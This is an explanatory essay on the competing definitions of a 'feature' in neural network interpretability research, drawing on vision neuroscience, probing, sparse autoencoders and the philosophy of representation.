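# What is a feature in a neural network? Competing definitions in interpretability research

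## What needs defining, and how should a definition be judged?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a picture or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The numbers used in those steps, often billions of them, are set by training rather than by hand, so the people who build a network know how it learns but not what it has learned. Interpretability researchers try to find out, largely by looking inside the network. They often explain a network by saying that it contains features, which it combines to reach its answers. An image classifier may have a feature for curves and another for dog snouts, and a language model may have one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

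Interpretability researchers have not agreed on what a feature is. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) calls the notion "central yet elusive". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 researchers, lists the nature of features among the field's most significant open questions.

### The basic terms

Neural networks process an input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them and passes on a new list. A very small layer might produce just three numbers, such as (1, 0, 2) for a picture of a cat. That list is the layer's activation vector for that picture. All the lists the layer could produce make up its activation space, which here has three dimensions, one for each number.

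Many layers end by applying an activation function to each coordinate separately, which makes individual coordinates special in those layers. Researchers call each one a neuron. A common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In the example, the first neuron has the value 1 and the third has the value 2.

We can also measure the vector along a slanted line. A direction is a line through the origin of activation space, specified by a vector of length one, such as (0.6, 0, 0.8). To find how far the cat picture's vector extends along this direction, we multiply the matching numbers and add the results: 0.6 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. A neuron is a direction that runs along one coordinate axis, such as (1, 0, 0).

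Some layers have no neurons in this sense. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper largely from the AI company Anthropic, explains why using the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. If we rotate all the embeddings and reverse the rotation in the weights that read them, the model behaves exactly as before, even though the coordinates have changed. So nothing in such a layer makes the first coordinate more meaningful than any other direction.

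Even where neurons exist, they are often poor units of explanation because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties of the input, such as cats and cars (Bereska and Gavves). A leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A space has only as many perpendicular directions as dimensions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A layer with thousands of neurons could therefore hold a great many features, with some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in small artificial networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (November 2026), describes superposition in large language models as still a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic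 neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons for every feature.

The talk of directions is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features as directions. The weak form of this hypothesis is that many features are directions, and the strong form is that all are.

Researchers look for features with several tools. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property, such as the language of a text, from activation vectors. A sparse autoencoder is a separate model trained to rebuild each activation vector from a few items in a large learned dictionary. Sharkey and colleagues call each item a latent, because people already use "feature" for several different ideas. Whether a latent is a feature is an open question. An intervention changes an internal state of the network, for example by adding a multiple of a direction to an activation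 vector, so that researchers can observe the effects downstream. Many researchers hope to move from single features to circuits, which are sets of connected internal parts that together carry out one task.

### An unsettled word

Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions in 2022. The first and broadest is that a feature is any function of the input. They found this too loose, because observed features looked like basic abstractions for reasoning about the data, and the same ones formed reliably in different models. For example, "cat" and "car" seemed to be features, but "cat plus car" seemed to be a mixture of features. The second definition is that features are properties people can understand. But AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist yet recognises, and it would be odd to deny that this was a feature.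 The third is that features are properties of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote the paper with this definition in mind, but called it "slightly circular" and did not commit to it. A footnote cites the philosopher Imre Lakatos on how often research depends on rethinking its definitions.

Researchers have proposed more definitions in the four years since, but they have not agreed on one. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, found no consensus in the literature and suggested the intuition that a feature is a unit of data useful for future computations. Bereska and Gavves define features as the units of a network's representations that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, list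 four things that interpretability researchers call features: neurons, directions, entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and parts of circuits. They attribute the ambiguity to "genuine disagreement" about the right level of analysis.

The same object can count as a feature under one of these definitions and not under another. For their own purposes, Joshi and colleagues count any subspace as a feature, meaning any line, plane or higher-dimensional counterpart through the origin, and treat whether it is meaningful as a separate question for experiment. By this definition, the "cat plus car" line is as much a feature as any other subspace. Barez and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that a feature be a geometric structure in activation space whose activation both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. Their survey is inconsistent about whether humans must be able to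 interpret the concept. They write that a concept need not have a natural human description, but then introduce features as representations of concepts that humans can interpret.

Some authors use "feature" for a property of the input and others for something inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) traces this inconsistency to a confusion familiar to philosophers. Deep learning theorists use the word in a third way. As *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) explains, they say that a network learns features when a measure of similarity between inputs, calculated from the network's gradients, changes during training. That definition is mathematically precise, but it does little to show what a particular network has learned.

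The choice of definition affects what researchers can conclude about a model. Elhage and colleagues write that a complete list of a model's features would make it easy to say that a particular feature, such as one for deceptive behaviour, does not exist. Whether a list is complete depends on what counts as a feature.

Seven candidates cover most of what researchers have proposed. A feature might be:

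- a concept that people can name, when the network represents it;
- a direction in activation space;
- a sparse latent variable of the data, that is, one of the hidden factors behind the inputs, only a few of which are present in any one input;
- whatever a large enough network would give its own neuron;
- whatever changes the network's behaviour in the right way when someone alters it;
- a unit of the network's own algorithm, comparable to a variable in a computer program;
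- an item in the shortest description of the network's activation vectors, an idea that Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply to sparse autoencoders.

### Four tests for a definition

*Does the definition come with a procedure?* An operational definition includes a way to check whether something in an actual network is a feature. "Whatever a sparse autoencoder finds" is operational, but "a fundamental unit of representation" needs an added method for recognising fundamental units. A procedure is less useful if its answer depends on arbitrary choices, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that sparse autoencoders do not give a unique decomposition of a model's activity.

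A definition should be usable by someone who doesn't already know the features. Otherwise it is circular, which can be hard to spot. Suppose a feature is defined as whatever a network represents linearly. Elhage and colleagues note that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be, so applying this definition requires the list of features it is supposed to supply. Probes have a related limitation. Someone has to choose a property before training a probe for it, so probing can test candidate features but not generate them.

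A definition should help us make predictions that could turn out false. It predicts nothing alone, so we have to test it together with the claim that networks contain features of that kind. If "feature" means "direction", the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is true by definition and no experiment can test it. Under a different definition, the hypothesis is an empirical claim that could be false, and Sharkey and colleagues report that it has failed for some models.

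*Does it cover the right cases?* A definition should include the things researchers agree to call features, such as curve detectors in image models or the gender direction in word embeddings, and exclude mere mixtures such as "cat plus car". Algebra alone doesn't distinguish the two. Suppose "cat" lies along (1, 0) and "car" along (0, 1). Then "cat plus car" lies along (1, 1) and "cat minus car" along (1, −1). Half the sum of these mixtures is "cat" and half their difference is "car", so each pair can be written as mixtures of the other. A definition therefore needs some other criterion for calling "cat" the feature, perhaps the statistics of the data or what later layers do with the activations, and the candidate definitions differ largely in which criterion they use.

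The fourth test is also less reliable for unfamiliar cases than for familiar ones. Most of the agreed examples come from researchers who were looking for things they could understand, and Barez and colleagues say that concepts which matter to a model but match no human category remain underexplored. What looks like a mixture to a person could be a single concept in the network. Disagreement with intuition therefore counts more against a definition when it concerns familiar examples, such as cats and curves, than when it concerns an unfamiliar pattern in a protein model, where the intuition may be wrong.

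Defining a feature as "any function of the input" passes some tests and fails others. The definition is clear, and researchers can apply it without already having a list of features. But it rules nothing out, so it predicts nothing, and it counts even "cat plus car" as a feature. Researchers can use these tests without assuming that exactly one definition will pass. Williams and colleagues question whether a network has a single true decomposition, and suggest that the most useful one may depend on what researchers want to do with it.

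### Blue and red, squares and circles

The candidate definitions conflict in a small example. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) compares ways neurons might represent a set of coloured shapes, taken from a 1989 paper by the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. In a simplified version, a network receives 1,000 pictures, each showing a single blue square, blue circle, red square or red circle. The four kinds are equally common, and the objects vary slightly in size and position, so no two pictures are identical. How many features does the network have?

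One answer is two, colour and shape. Another is four, one for each kind of object. A third is 1,000, one per image. (Someone who counts blue, red, square and circle separately also arrives at four, but it is a different four. The first answer treats colour as one feature with two values.)

Two simple codes match the first two answers:

| Object | Two neurons (colour, shape) | Four neurons (one per kind) |
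|---|---|---|
| Blue square | (1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Blue circle | (1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Red square | (0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Red circle | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

Both codes distinguish the four kinds of object, but they make different things easy. Suppose that a neuron in the next layer should respond only to blue squares and red circles, and that it responds when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold *t*. With the four-neuron code, this works if the first and last neurons have a weight of 1, the others have a weight of 0, and *t* is one half. With the two-neuron code, it is impossible. If the weights are *u* and *v*, responding to (1, 1) and (0, 0) requires *u* + *v* > *t* and 0 > *t*, which together give *u* + *v* > 2*t*. But not responding to (1, 0) and (0, 1) requires *u* ≤ *t* and *v* ≤ *t*, which give *u* + *v* ≤ 2*t*, a contradiction. The advantage of coding colour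 and shape separately is that it saves more neurons as the variety grows. With ten colours and ten shapes, one neuron per kind of object takes 100 neurons, while one per colour and one per shape takes 20.

Checking which code the network uses would not settle the count, because two researchers could agree about every number in the network and still disagree about which features it has. In the four-neuron code, the sum of the third and fourth numbers is 1 for every red object and 0 for every blue one, so a probe for "red" would work perfectly. Olah thinks that a network with this kind of code still should not count as having a "red" feature. Someone who thinks that a feature is any direction from which one can read a property would say that it has one.

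Sparse autoencoders are trained to describe each input with few active items. Taken too far, this aim leads to one feature per image, because a dictionary with a separate item for each picture needs only one active item at a time. Sharkey and colleagues note that making dictionaries ever larger and sparser eventually produces one item per data point. Ayonrinde and colleagues saw this tendency in sparse autoencoders trained on handwritten digits, where the sparsest dictionaries contained items resembling whole digits from the dataset. The obvious objection is that a dictionary made this way from 1,000 pictures has no item for picture 1,001, even if that picture shows another blue square.

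## Does "feature" mean a property of the input or something inside the network?

Researchers use the word both ways, often in the same paper. If a network has learned to recognise curves, "the curve feature" can mean the curves in the pictures or the neuron that responds to them. In early vision research, "feature" meant the thing detected. Researchers began to use it for the detector as well when they turned to networks that learn their own detectors.

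### Features of the light

Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, recorded the activity of single fibres in a frog's optic nerve. They placed the frog facing the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere and moved small objects across that surface with a magnet held outside. Earlier physiologists had mainly tested the eye with spots of light, but Lettvin and colleagues also wanted to show the frog things it might eat or flee from.

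They found four main groups of fibres, which responded to sharp edges, small dark curved objects, moving edges and dimming. The fibres for small curved objects did not respond when the researchers waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye. These fibres responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but not when the object was fixed to the photograph and moved with it. The researchers were tempted to call them "bug perceivers".

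In this paper, a feature is a property of the light. Describing earlier experiments, Lettvin and colleagues wrote that "each fiber measures a certain feature of the whole distribution of light". They called the fibres detectors and named each kind after the stimulus quality that excited it most. This convention is convenient, but it gives a detector and what it detects almost the same name.

The frog researchers thanked Oliver Selfridge, whose experiments with pattern-recognising machines had helped prompt their work. Selfridge (1959), in *Pandemonium*, proposed a machine made of many fairly independent modules, called demons, that work in parallel and improve with experience. Textbooks usually present it as a machine for reading letters. In a retelling by C. George Boeree, "feature demons" called "vertical", "belly" and "leg" each call out when their part of a letter is present. The demons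 for B, D and K each listen for two of these parts, while the demon for R listens for all three, so it calls loudest when an R appears. The features here are the strokes in the letter, but the demons that detect them have the same names.

In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, Barlow (1969) described the frog's cells as performing "feature extraction", which engineers were coming to regard as a necessary first step in recognising complex patterns. The paper also summarises David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's account of the cat's visual cortex. A simple cell responds to a bar at one angle and in one place because it adds up signals from a suitable set of cells at the previous stage. A complex cell adds up signals from many simple cells tuned to the same angle in different places, so it responds to the bar in any of those places. Scientists came to call simple cells edge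 detectors, and the feature was the edge they detected.

Barlow used "trigger feature" for the property of the stimulus that a cell is tuned to, such as movement in a particular direction, and suggested that the cell's firing rate shows how certain it is that this property is present. For a cell that detects brightening, the measure of certainty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of receiving so much light if the light had not become brighter. With base-ten logarithms, a probability of one in a thousand gives a certainty of 3. On this account, the feature is the brightening, and the firing rate is evidence for it.

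Barlow kept this usage in his 1972 "neuron doctrine", a set of proposals about how single neurons give rise to perception. One proposal was that rapid firing corresponds to high certainty that the trigger feature is present. Mollon (1977), in *The Feature Detector*, likewise described neurons that detect "features of the physical environment".

### How the word moved inside the network

In statistical pattern recognition, a feature is a measurable property of an example, which we can think of as a column in a table. A spam filter might use a table with one row per email, one column for how often the word "free" occurs and another for whether the recipient knows the sender. These are properties of the input, but engineers can also calculate new columns. For example, subtracting year of birth from year of death gives a person's age at death to within a year.

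Each layer of a neural network uses numbers computed by the previous layer, much as a spam filter uses word counts. Engineers naturally called these numbers learned features, even though they are also the activations of neurons. Similarly, in image networks, a "feature map" is the grid of outputs from applying one detector across the whole picture. In both terms, "feature" refers to something at least partly inside the network.

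Distributed representations made it harder to equate the detector with a single neuron. In the 1980s, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described networks that represent each thing by a pattern of activity over many units, with each unit helping to represent many things. They said units stood for "microfeatures" of an item, so a microfeature was still a property of the item being represented. But if the information is spread over many units, researchers also need a name for whatever in the network carries one part of it.

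Olah calls that carrier a "feature direction" in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). Word embeddings might have one direction for singular and plural, one for male and female, and one for large and small. Olah considers such a representation distributed because different directions represent independent aspects of a word. On this reading, it would still be distributed if we rotated the space so that each of these directions ran along a single coordinate.

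*Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article by Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, used the word "feature" in a way that fits either sense. To find out what a neuron responds to, a program starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the image to make the neuron more active. The finished image shows a pattern in the input, but the researcher gets it by first choosing a part of the network, so the visualised feature could be either the pattern or the neuron.

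By 2020 the internal sense was prominent. *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, launched the Circuits programme for explaining image networks part by part. It claims that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and that weights connect them. Features in this sense must be inside the network, because weights connect neurons or combinations of neurons. Yet the same paper describes neurons as recognising "dog related features, including heads", which are in the images.

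### Vehicle and content

The philosopher Iwan Williams collected these passages in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024) and argued that interpretability researchers were conflating two aspects of representation. In philosophy, the vehicle is the internal state that represents something, and the content is what it represents. On a map, the lines are vehicles and the territory is the content. In an image network, a vehicle might be a neuron or a direction, and its content might be dog heads or fur.

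Williams and colleagues later gave a fuller account of how vehicles and contents are related. Vehicles affect one another and produce the network's output. Contents are conditions outside the network that matter to its task, and we refer to them to explain what the vehicles do. For example, it is a fact about vehicles that one neuron excites another. We can see why that connection is useful once we know that the first neuron represents wheels and the second represents cars.

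*Toy Models of Superposition* shows how easily the two senses merge. Elhage and colleagues write that networks have "features of the input represented as directions in activation space". Taken literally, this distinguishes features from the directions that represent them. The paper's notation does too. Each feature *f* has a direction *W*, and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. But the paper also describes features as "activating", a word that suits neurons but not properties of the input such as colour. It then describes features as corresponding to directions, which makes it easy to start treating them as directions.

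The same thing happens in the paper's preferred definition, the one about large enough networks. It also defines features as properties of the input, but its example is that curve detectors appear reliably in vision models "and so are a feature". A curve detector is not a property of a picture, so by that definition the feature should be curves, or the presence of a curve.

Context often makes the meaning obvious, but some important claims depend on which sense is meant. Superposition, for example, means having more features than dimensions. If a feature were just a direction, any layer with two neurons would meet that condition, because a plane contains infinitely many directions. The claim is interesting because the features are properties of the input, and the layer gives separate directions to more of them than it has dimensions. Similarly, a polysemantic neuron is one that responds to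 several properties of the input.

This distinction can also affect claims about a model's safety. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model that needs to represent the world will probably have to represent unsavoury behaviour. To follow the plot of a crime novel, for example, a model needs some way to represent deception. Finding an internal representation of deception therefore does not show that the model deceives anyone. They suggest a more specific claim, that the features for deceptive behaviour take no part in certain circuits. To check this, researchers would have to identify the internal representations and trace what they affect.

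Williams's post uses the distinction to separate questions about content from questions about vehicles. Whether a vision model represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things is a question about content. Questions about vehicles include which layer holds the representation and whether it is a single neuron or a direction that combines several. The two kinds of question may need different methods. A probe that detects dogs from a layer's activations with perfect accuracy could be using fluffiness if every fluffy thing in the test pictures is a dog. Adding pictures of fluffy cushions would help a researcher who had already found the direction work out whether it represents dogs or fluffiness.

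One commenter on the post thought another ambiguity was harder to keep straight. Some researchers identify features by the local statistics of activations, and others by their effect on the network's whole computation. The commenter thought the difference between the world and the model causes less confusion, because either way a feature is one part of a whole that has been divided up. This seems right, since deciding that features are inside the network does not settle which of the infinitely many directions are features. But the distinction still helps us see which definitions are rival answers to the same question.

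### Which candidates define which

Most of the seven candidates mainly define one or the other:

| Candidate definition | Mainly defines | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A concept that people can name | Content | Which internal state represents the concept |
| A direction in activation space | Vehicle | What the direction represents, if anything |
| A sparse latent variable of the data | Content | Which internal state represents the variable |
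| What a large enough network would give its own neuron | Content | How a smaller network represents it |
| Whatever changes behaviour in the right way when altered | Vehicle | Which change is the right one, which depends on the content |
| A unit of the network's own algorithm | Vehicle | Whether the unit stands for anything in the input |
| An item in the shortest description of the activation vectors | Vehicle | What the item represents |

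Some definitions that seem to compete are therefore compatible. If a network uses a direction to represent a concept that people can name, one researcher can call the concept a feature and another can call the direction a feature without disagreeing about the network. But two definitions of what is represented do conflict. Suppose the hidden factors behind a set of protein structures match no concept that any chemist has. Those factors would be features if features are sparse latent variables, but not if features are concepts people can name.

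The division isn't perfectly clean. The definition based on a large enough network is about properties of the input, but it identifies them by what another network would have inside it to represent them. "Latent" is ambiguous in the same way as "feature", since it can mean a hidden factor behind the inputs or an item in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Researchers hope that the dictionary items match the hidden factors, but the shared name doesn't guarantee that they do.

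We could also define a feature as a vehicle together with its content. The definition by Barez and colleagues comes close, since it ties a geometric structure to a concept. Such a definition removes the ambiguity, but to apply it we have to know what a vehicle represents, and philosophers still disagree about this even for the cells in the frog's eye. The definition may also exclude parts of a network's algorithm that correspond to nothing in the input.

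### Any function of the input

In the broadest definition based on content, a feature is any function of the input, meaning any rule that assigns a number to every possible input. For example, a function could assign 1 to pictures that contain a cat and 0 to the rest, or assign each picture its average brightness.

Elhage and colleagues attribute this definition to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which studied why tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to people, can make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues argued that classifiers rely on patterns that predict the correct label but that people don't notice. A broad definition suited this argument because it didn't refer to human concepts. They then defined a narrower group, useful features, as those correlated with the label.

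Without a further condition, the definition admits an enormous number of features. In the example of the blue and red squares and circles, a yes-or-no property is a choice of which of the four kinds get a yes, so there are 2⁴, or 16, such properties. Two of them give every kind the same answer, which leaves 14. These include "blue" and "square", but also "blue square or red circle" and "anything except a blue circle". If properties can also distinguish individual pictures, the same count for a set of 1,000 pictures is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 2, which is more than 10³⁰⁰. Both counts cover only functions with yes-or-no values.

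This list of functions also doesn't depend on the network, so it is the same for a trained classifier and an untrained one. Counting only the functions that some neuron or direction in the network computes doesn't help much, because even a neuron with random weights computes a function of the input. An untrained network would therefore still have many features.

Elhage and colleagues object that "cat plus car" is as good a function of the input as "cat". It might give 1 for a picture with only a cat or only a car, 2 for one with both and 0 for the rest. In the 2022 essay on interpretable bases, Olah makes the same complaint about a detector for cars and cats, since cars seem to be an important hidden variable behind the pictures, while "car and cat" seems to be an arbitrary mixture.

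If any function of the input counts as a feature, then "cat plus car" is one feature, and we have no reason to call a neuron that responds to cats and cars polysemantic. The same is true of every neuron, because some single function describes whatever it responds to. This definition therefore rules out polysemanticity by stipulation, whereas the theory of superposition was meant to explain it.

Mixtures may sometimes be features. A combined detector would be useful in a network trained to sort pictures into "cats and cars" and "everything else", so whether a mixture is arbitrary may depend on the task as well as the data. But a definition should leave open whether "cat plus car" is a feature of a particular network, and under this definition it always is.

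Elhage and colleagues also objected that the same features, such as curve detectors, recur across models. If networks learned arbitrary functions from such a vast collection, we would not expect the same ones to keep appearing. So something distinguishes these functions from the rest, and Elhage and colleagues want the word "feature" to capture it.

A defender of the broad definition could reply that a definition doesn't have to explain this. We could call every function a feature and then investigate why networks learn some features and not others. That position is consistent, and Joshi and colleagues do something similar with subspaces. But we would then need another word for the functions that networks keep learning, and we would disagree about what that word means instead.

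A similarly broad idea is common in machine learning under the name "representation". *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, describes several conceptions of representation. In the loosest, an internal state represents anything it carries information about, so any non-constant function of some data represents that data. This conception is useful because researchers can ask whether a layer separates independent factors, or how much information it keeps about a task, without first arguing about whether its activity really is a representation.

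The drawback of the loosest conception is that it counts a person's heart rate as representing their excitement, and green leaves as representing past sunshine. Baker and colleagues also point out that it cannot be used to identify misrepresentation. In their example, a person wearing glasses that flip the image entering their eyes reaches left for an object on the right. Intuitively, the person's visual system misrepresents where the object is, but it carries just as much information as it would without the glasses.

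The same problem affects features if we define a neuron's feature as the exact function it computes. Suppose a curve detector sometimes responds to a patch of straight fur. We would like to call this a mistake, but the function includes the response to fur, so by this definition the neuron has detected its feature perfectly. To call the response an error, we need a reason to say that the feature is curves and not "curves or that sort of fur".

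### Objects, properties, relations and propositions

Most examples of features in image networks are properties, such as being red, or kinds of object, such as dogs. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2025 that general talk of "features" hides how many kinds of content a network might represent. As Williams and colleagues explain, these could include objects (the Golden Gate Bridge), properties (being red), relations (being the capital of something) and propositions, which can be true or false (that Paris is the capital of France).

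A proposition is more than a list of the concepts in it. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same concepts, but one could be true while the other is false. The same applies to pictures. Suppose a network represents a red triangle and a blue square by activating vehicles for "red", "blue", "triangle" and "square". A blue triangle and a red square would activate the same four, so something else would have to show which colour goes with which shape. Elhage and colleagues mention this difficulty, known in neuroscience as the binding problem, but set it aside.

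A complete list of the objects and properties that a network represents could still leave out what it represents about them. Williams and colleagues regard it as an open question whether and how models build representations of propositions from representations of smaller parts. If they do, some features might correspond to parts of a proposition and others to the entire proposition, and a definition that fits one kind may not fit the other.

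Philosophers distinguish a proposition from someone's attitude to it. A person who believes that the house is on fire and a person who intends to set it on fire represent the same proposition, but we would expect them to act very differently. If a researcher found a direction in a language model and labelled it "the house is on fire", the label would state the proposition that the direction represents, but not which attitude, if any, the model had to that proposition.

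## Is a feature a concept that people can name?

Researchers usually introduce features with examples that have names, such as curves, dog snouts and the Golden Gate Bridge. The simplest definition generalizes from these examples. In the version that Elhage and colleagues considered, a feature is the presence of a human-understandable concept in the input. The presence of a dog in a picture is a feature because people understand what a dog is, and a network has that feature if it represents dogs.

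Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires a structure in activation space to both predict a concept and have a causal effect on it. Their example is a neuron for "blue" that is very active when a language model processes the word "blue" and nearly inactive otherwise. Changing the neuron's activity also shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things. They define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that we can identify in different contexts. "Financial institution" is a concept, but the word "bank" is not, because it can also mean the side of a river.

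Barez and colleagues tie features, but not concepts, to human interpretation. Under their usage, a pattern in a protein model that has no name could be a concept but not a feature. In practice, most researchers study concepts that people can name, and their main procedures all compare the network with something that a person or a language model can describe.

### Matching neurons to labelled pictures

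In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) started with a list of concepts. They merged several image datasets into one with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials and colours. Most labels marked the pixels where the concept appeared.

Bau and colleagues studied image networks in which each neuron produces a grid of activations, one for each region of the picture. For every neuron, they found the level that only 0.5% of its activations exceed. They enlarged the grid to the size of the picture and highlighted the places above that level. They compared the highlighted area with the labelled area for each concept by dividing the number of pixels in both areas by the number in at least one. If this score was above 0.04, they counted the neuron as a detector for that concept. If several concepts passed, they labelled the neuron with the highest-scoring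 one.

This threshold is low. Suppose a neuron highlights 1,000 pixels across the dataset, lamps cover 1,000 pixels, and 80 pixels are in both. The score is 80 / 1,920, or about 0.042, so the neuron counts as a lamp detector even though 92% of what it highlights is not a lamp. Bau and colleagues report that a different threshold changes the number of detectors but not which networks have more of them. The method is therefore better for comparing networks than for counting the features in a single network.

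They also asked people to check the labels. Raters saw 15 pictures with a neuron's most active regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of those regions. In the highest layer tested, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that people had written. In the lowest layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. These results cover only neurons that people had already interpreted.

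One experiment suggests that the matches reflect something real about the network. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated one layer's activation space, which preserves all the information in it, and repeated the matching. They found 80% fewer distinct concepts. If nameable concepts lay along most directions, the rotation should have made little difference.

### Starting from a chosen concept

A network may represent a concept with a combination of neurons, so Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, looked for directions in activation space rather than single neurons. The user collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and a second set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the activation vectors of the two sets. The "concept activation vector" for stripes is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

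The method always produces a vector, even if the pictures in the first set have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore tested whether the direction mattered to the network's answers. For each picture of a zebra, they calculated whether a tiny step in the stripes direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". If the step would do so for 90 of 100 pictures, stripes get a score of 0.9. They repeated this, typically 500 times, with new sets of random pictures. The concept counted as relevant to zebras only if the scores differed significantly from 0.5.

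Passing this test does not show that the user has named the direction correctly. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", the three most similar pictures showed pinstripes, so the vector may have represented suits as much as executives. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that these vectors can be inconsistent between layers, entangled with vectors for other concepts, and dependent on where in the picture the concept appears.

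Researchers often count a concept as present in a network if a probe for it does well on new inputs. But the probe might have learned to do the task on its own, using information in the network's vectors that has little to do with the concept.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes can learn in this way. They trained probes on activation vectors from ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from a set of 45 tags. For comparison, they created a control task by giving every distinct word a random tag and keeping it fixed. "Dog" might always get the tag for an adverb, for example. ELMo had no reason to represent these arbitrary groups of words, but the probes learned many of them:

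| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on arbitrary tags | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the small neural network was slightly more accurate with arbitrary answers (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%). If high accuracy were enough to make something a feature, many random groups of words would be features. We can exclude them because we already know that "verb" is a concept and a random list is not, but we can't learn this from the probe's accuracy.

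Hewitt and Liang call the difference in the last column selectivity, and it can change the conclusion of an experiment. A linear probe predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%). But the probe's selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 points, because the first layer made individual words easier to memorise.

Other researchers have disputed how to interpret these controls. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached 74.48% on arbitrary tags, which would make it the least selective probe in that paper, although another experiment in the paper pointed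 to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that a network's vectors cannot contain information about random labels. This objection seems fair, since the labels depend only on the word's identity, and the vectors do contain that information.

Researchers still use control tasks, and now design them around the specific shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which activation vectors from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers patch them in. Vectors from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among vectors from the same position, and all 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. Even when a probe passes such a control, the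 network may not use the concept that the probe reads.

### Labels written by language models

Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder without choosing concepts in advance, then try to name its latents. An autoencoder can have millions of latents, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open-source system that uses language models to write and test the labels, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024).

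One language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a short description of what they have in common. Another model then uses the description to make predictions, and their accuracy measures how well the description matches the latent. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three common tests. In simulation, the model predicts how active the latent is on each token (a word or part of a word). In detection, it picks out the passages that activate the latent. In "fuzzing", it judges whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the latent.

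A label can score well and still be a poor description of what a neuron responds to. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They sampled 300 labels from the top 0.6% by score and tested them on new sentences. On average, a neuron responded to 64% of the phrases that fitted its label, and only 50% of the phrases it responded to fitted the label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday".

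Huang and colleagues explain how such errors escape the usual test. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The test used ten passages, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. The five activating passages would all contain "2000", and the random ones would rarely contain "2001", so the wrong half of the label would go unnoticed.

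Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found a similar problem in latents without relying on labels. They showed a language model passages that activated a latent, asked it to write similar ones, and checked whether the new passages activated the latent too. Of 1,347 latents with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) responded to half or fewer of the new passages. Human raters judged 79% of a sample of the missed passages indistinguishable from the originals, so poorly written passages do not explain most of the misses. The true failure rate could be higher or lower, because the study excluded rare latents and those that needed a longer context.

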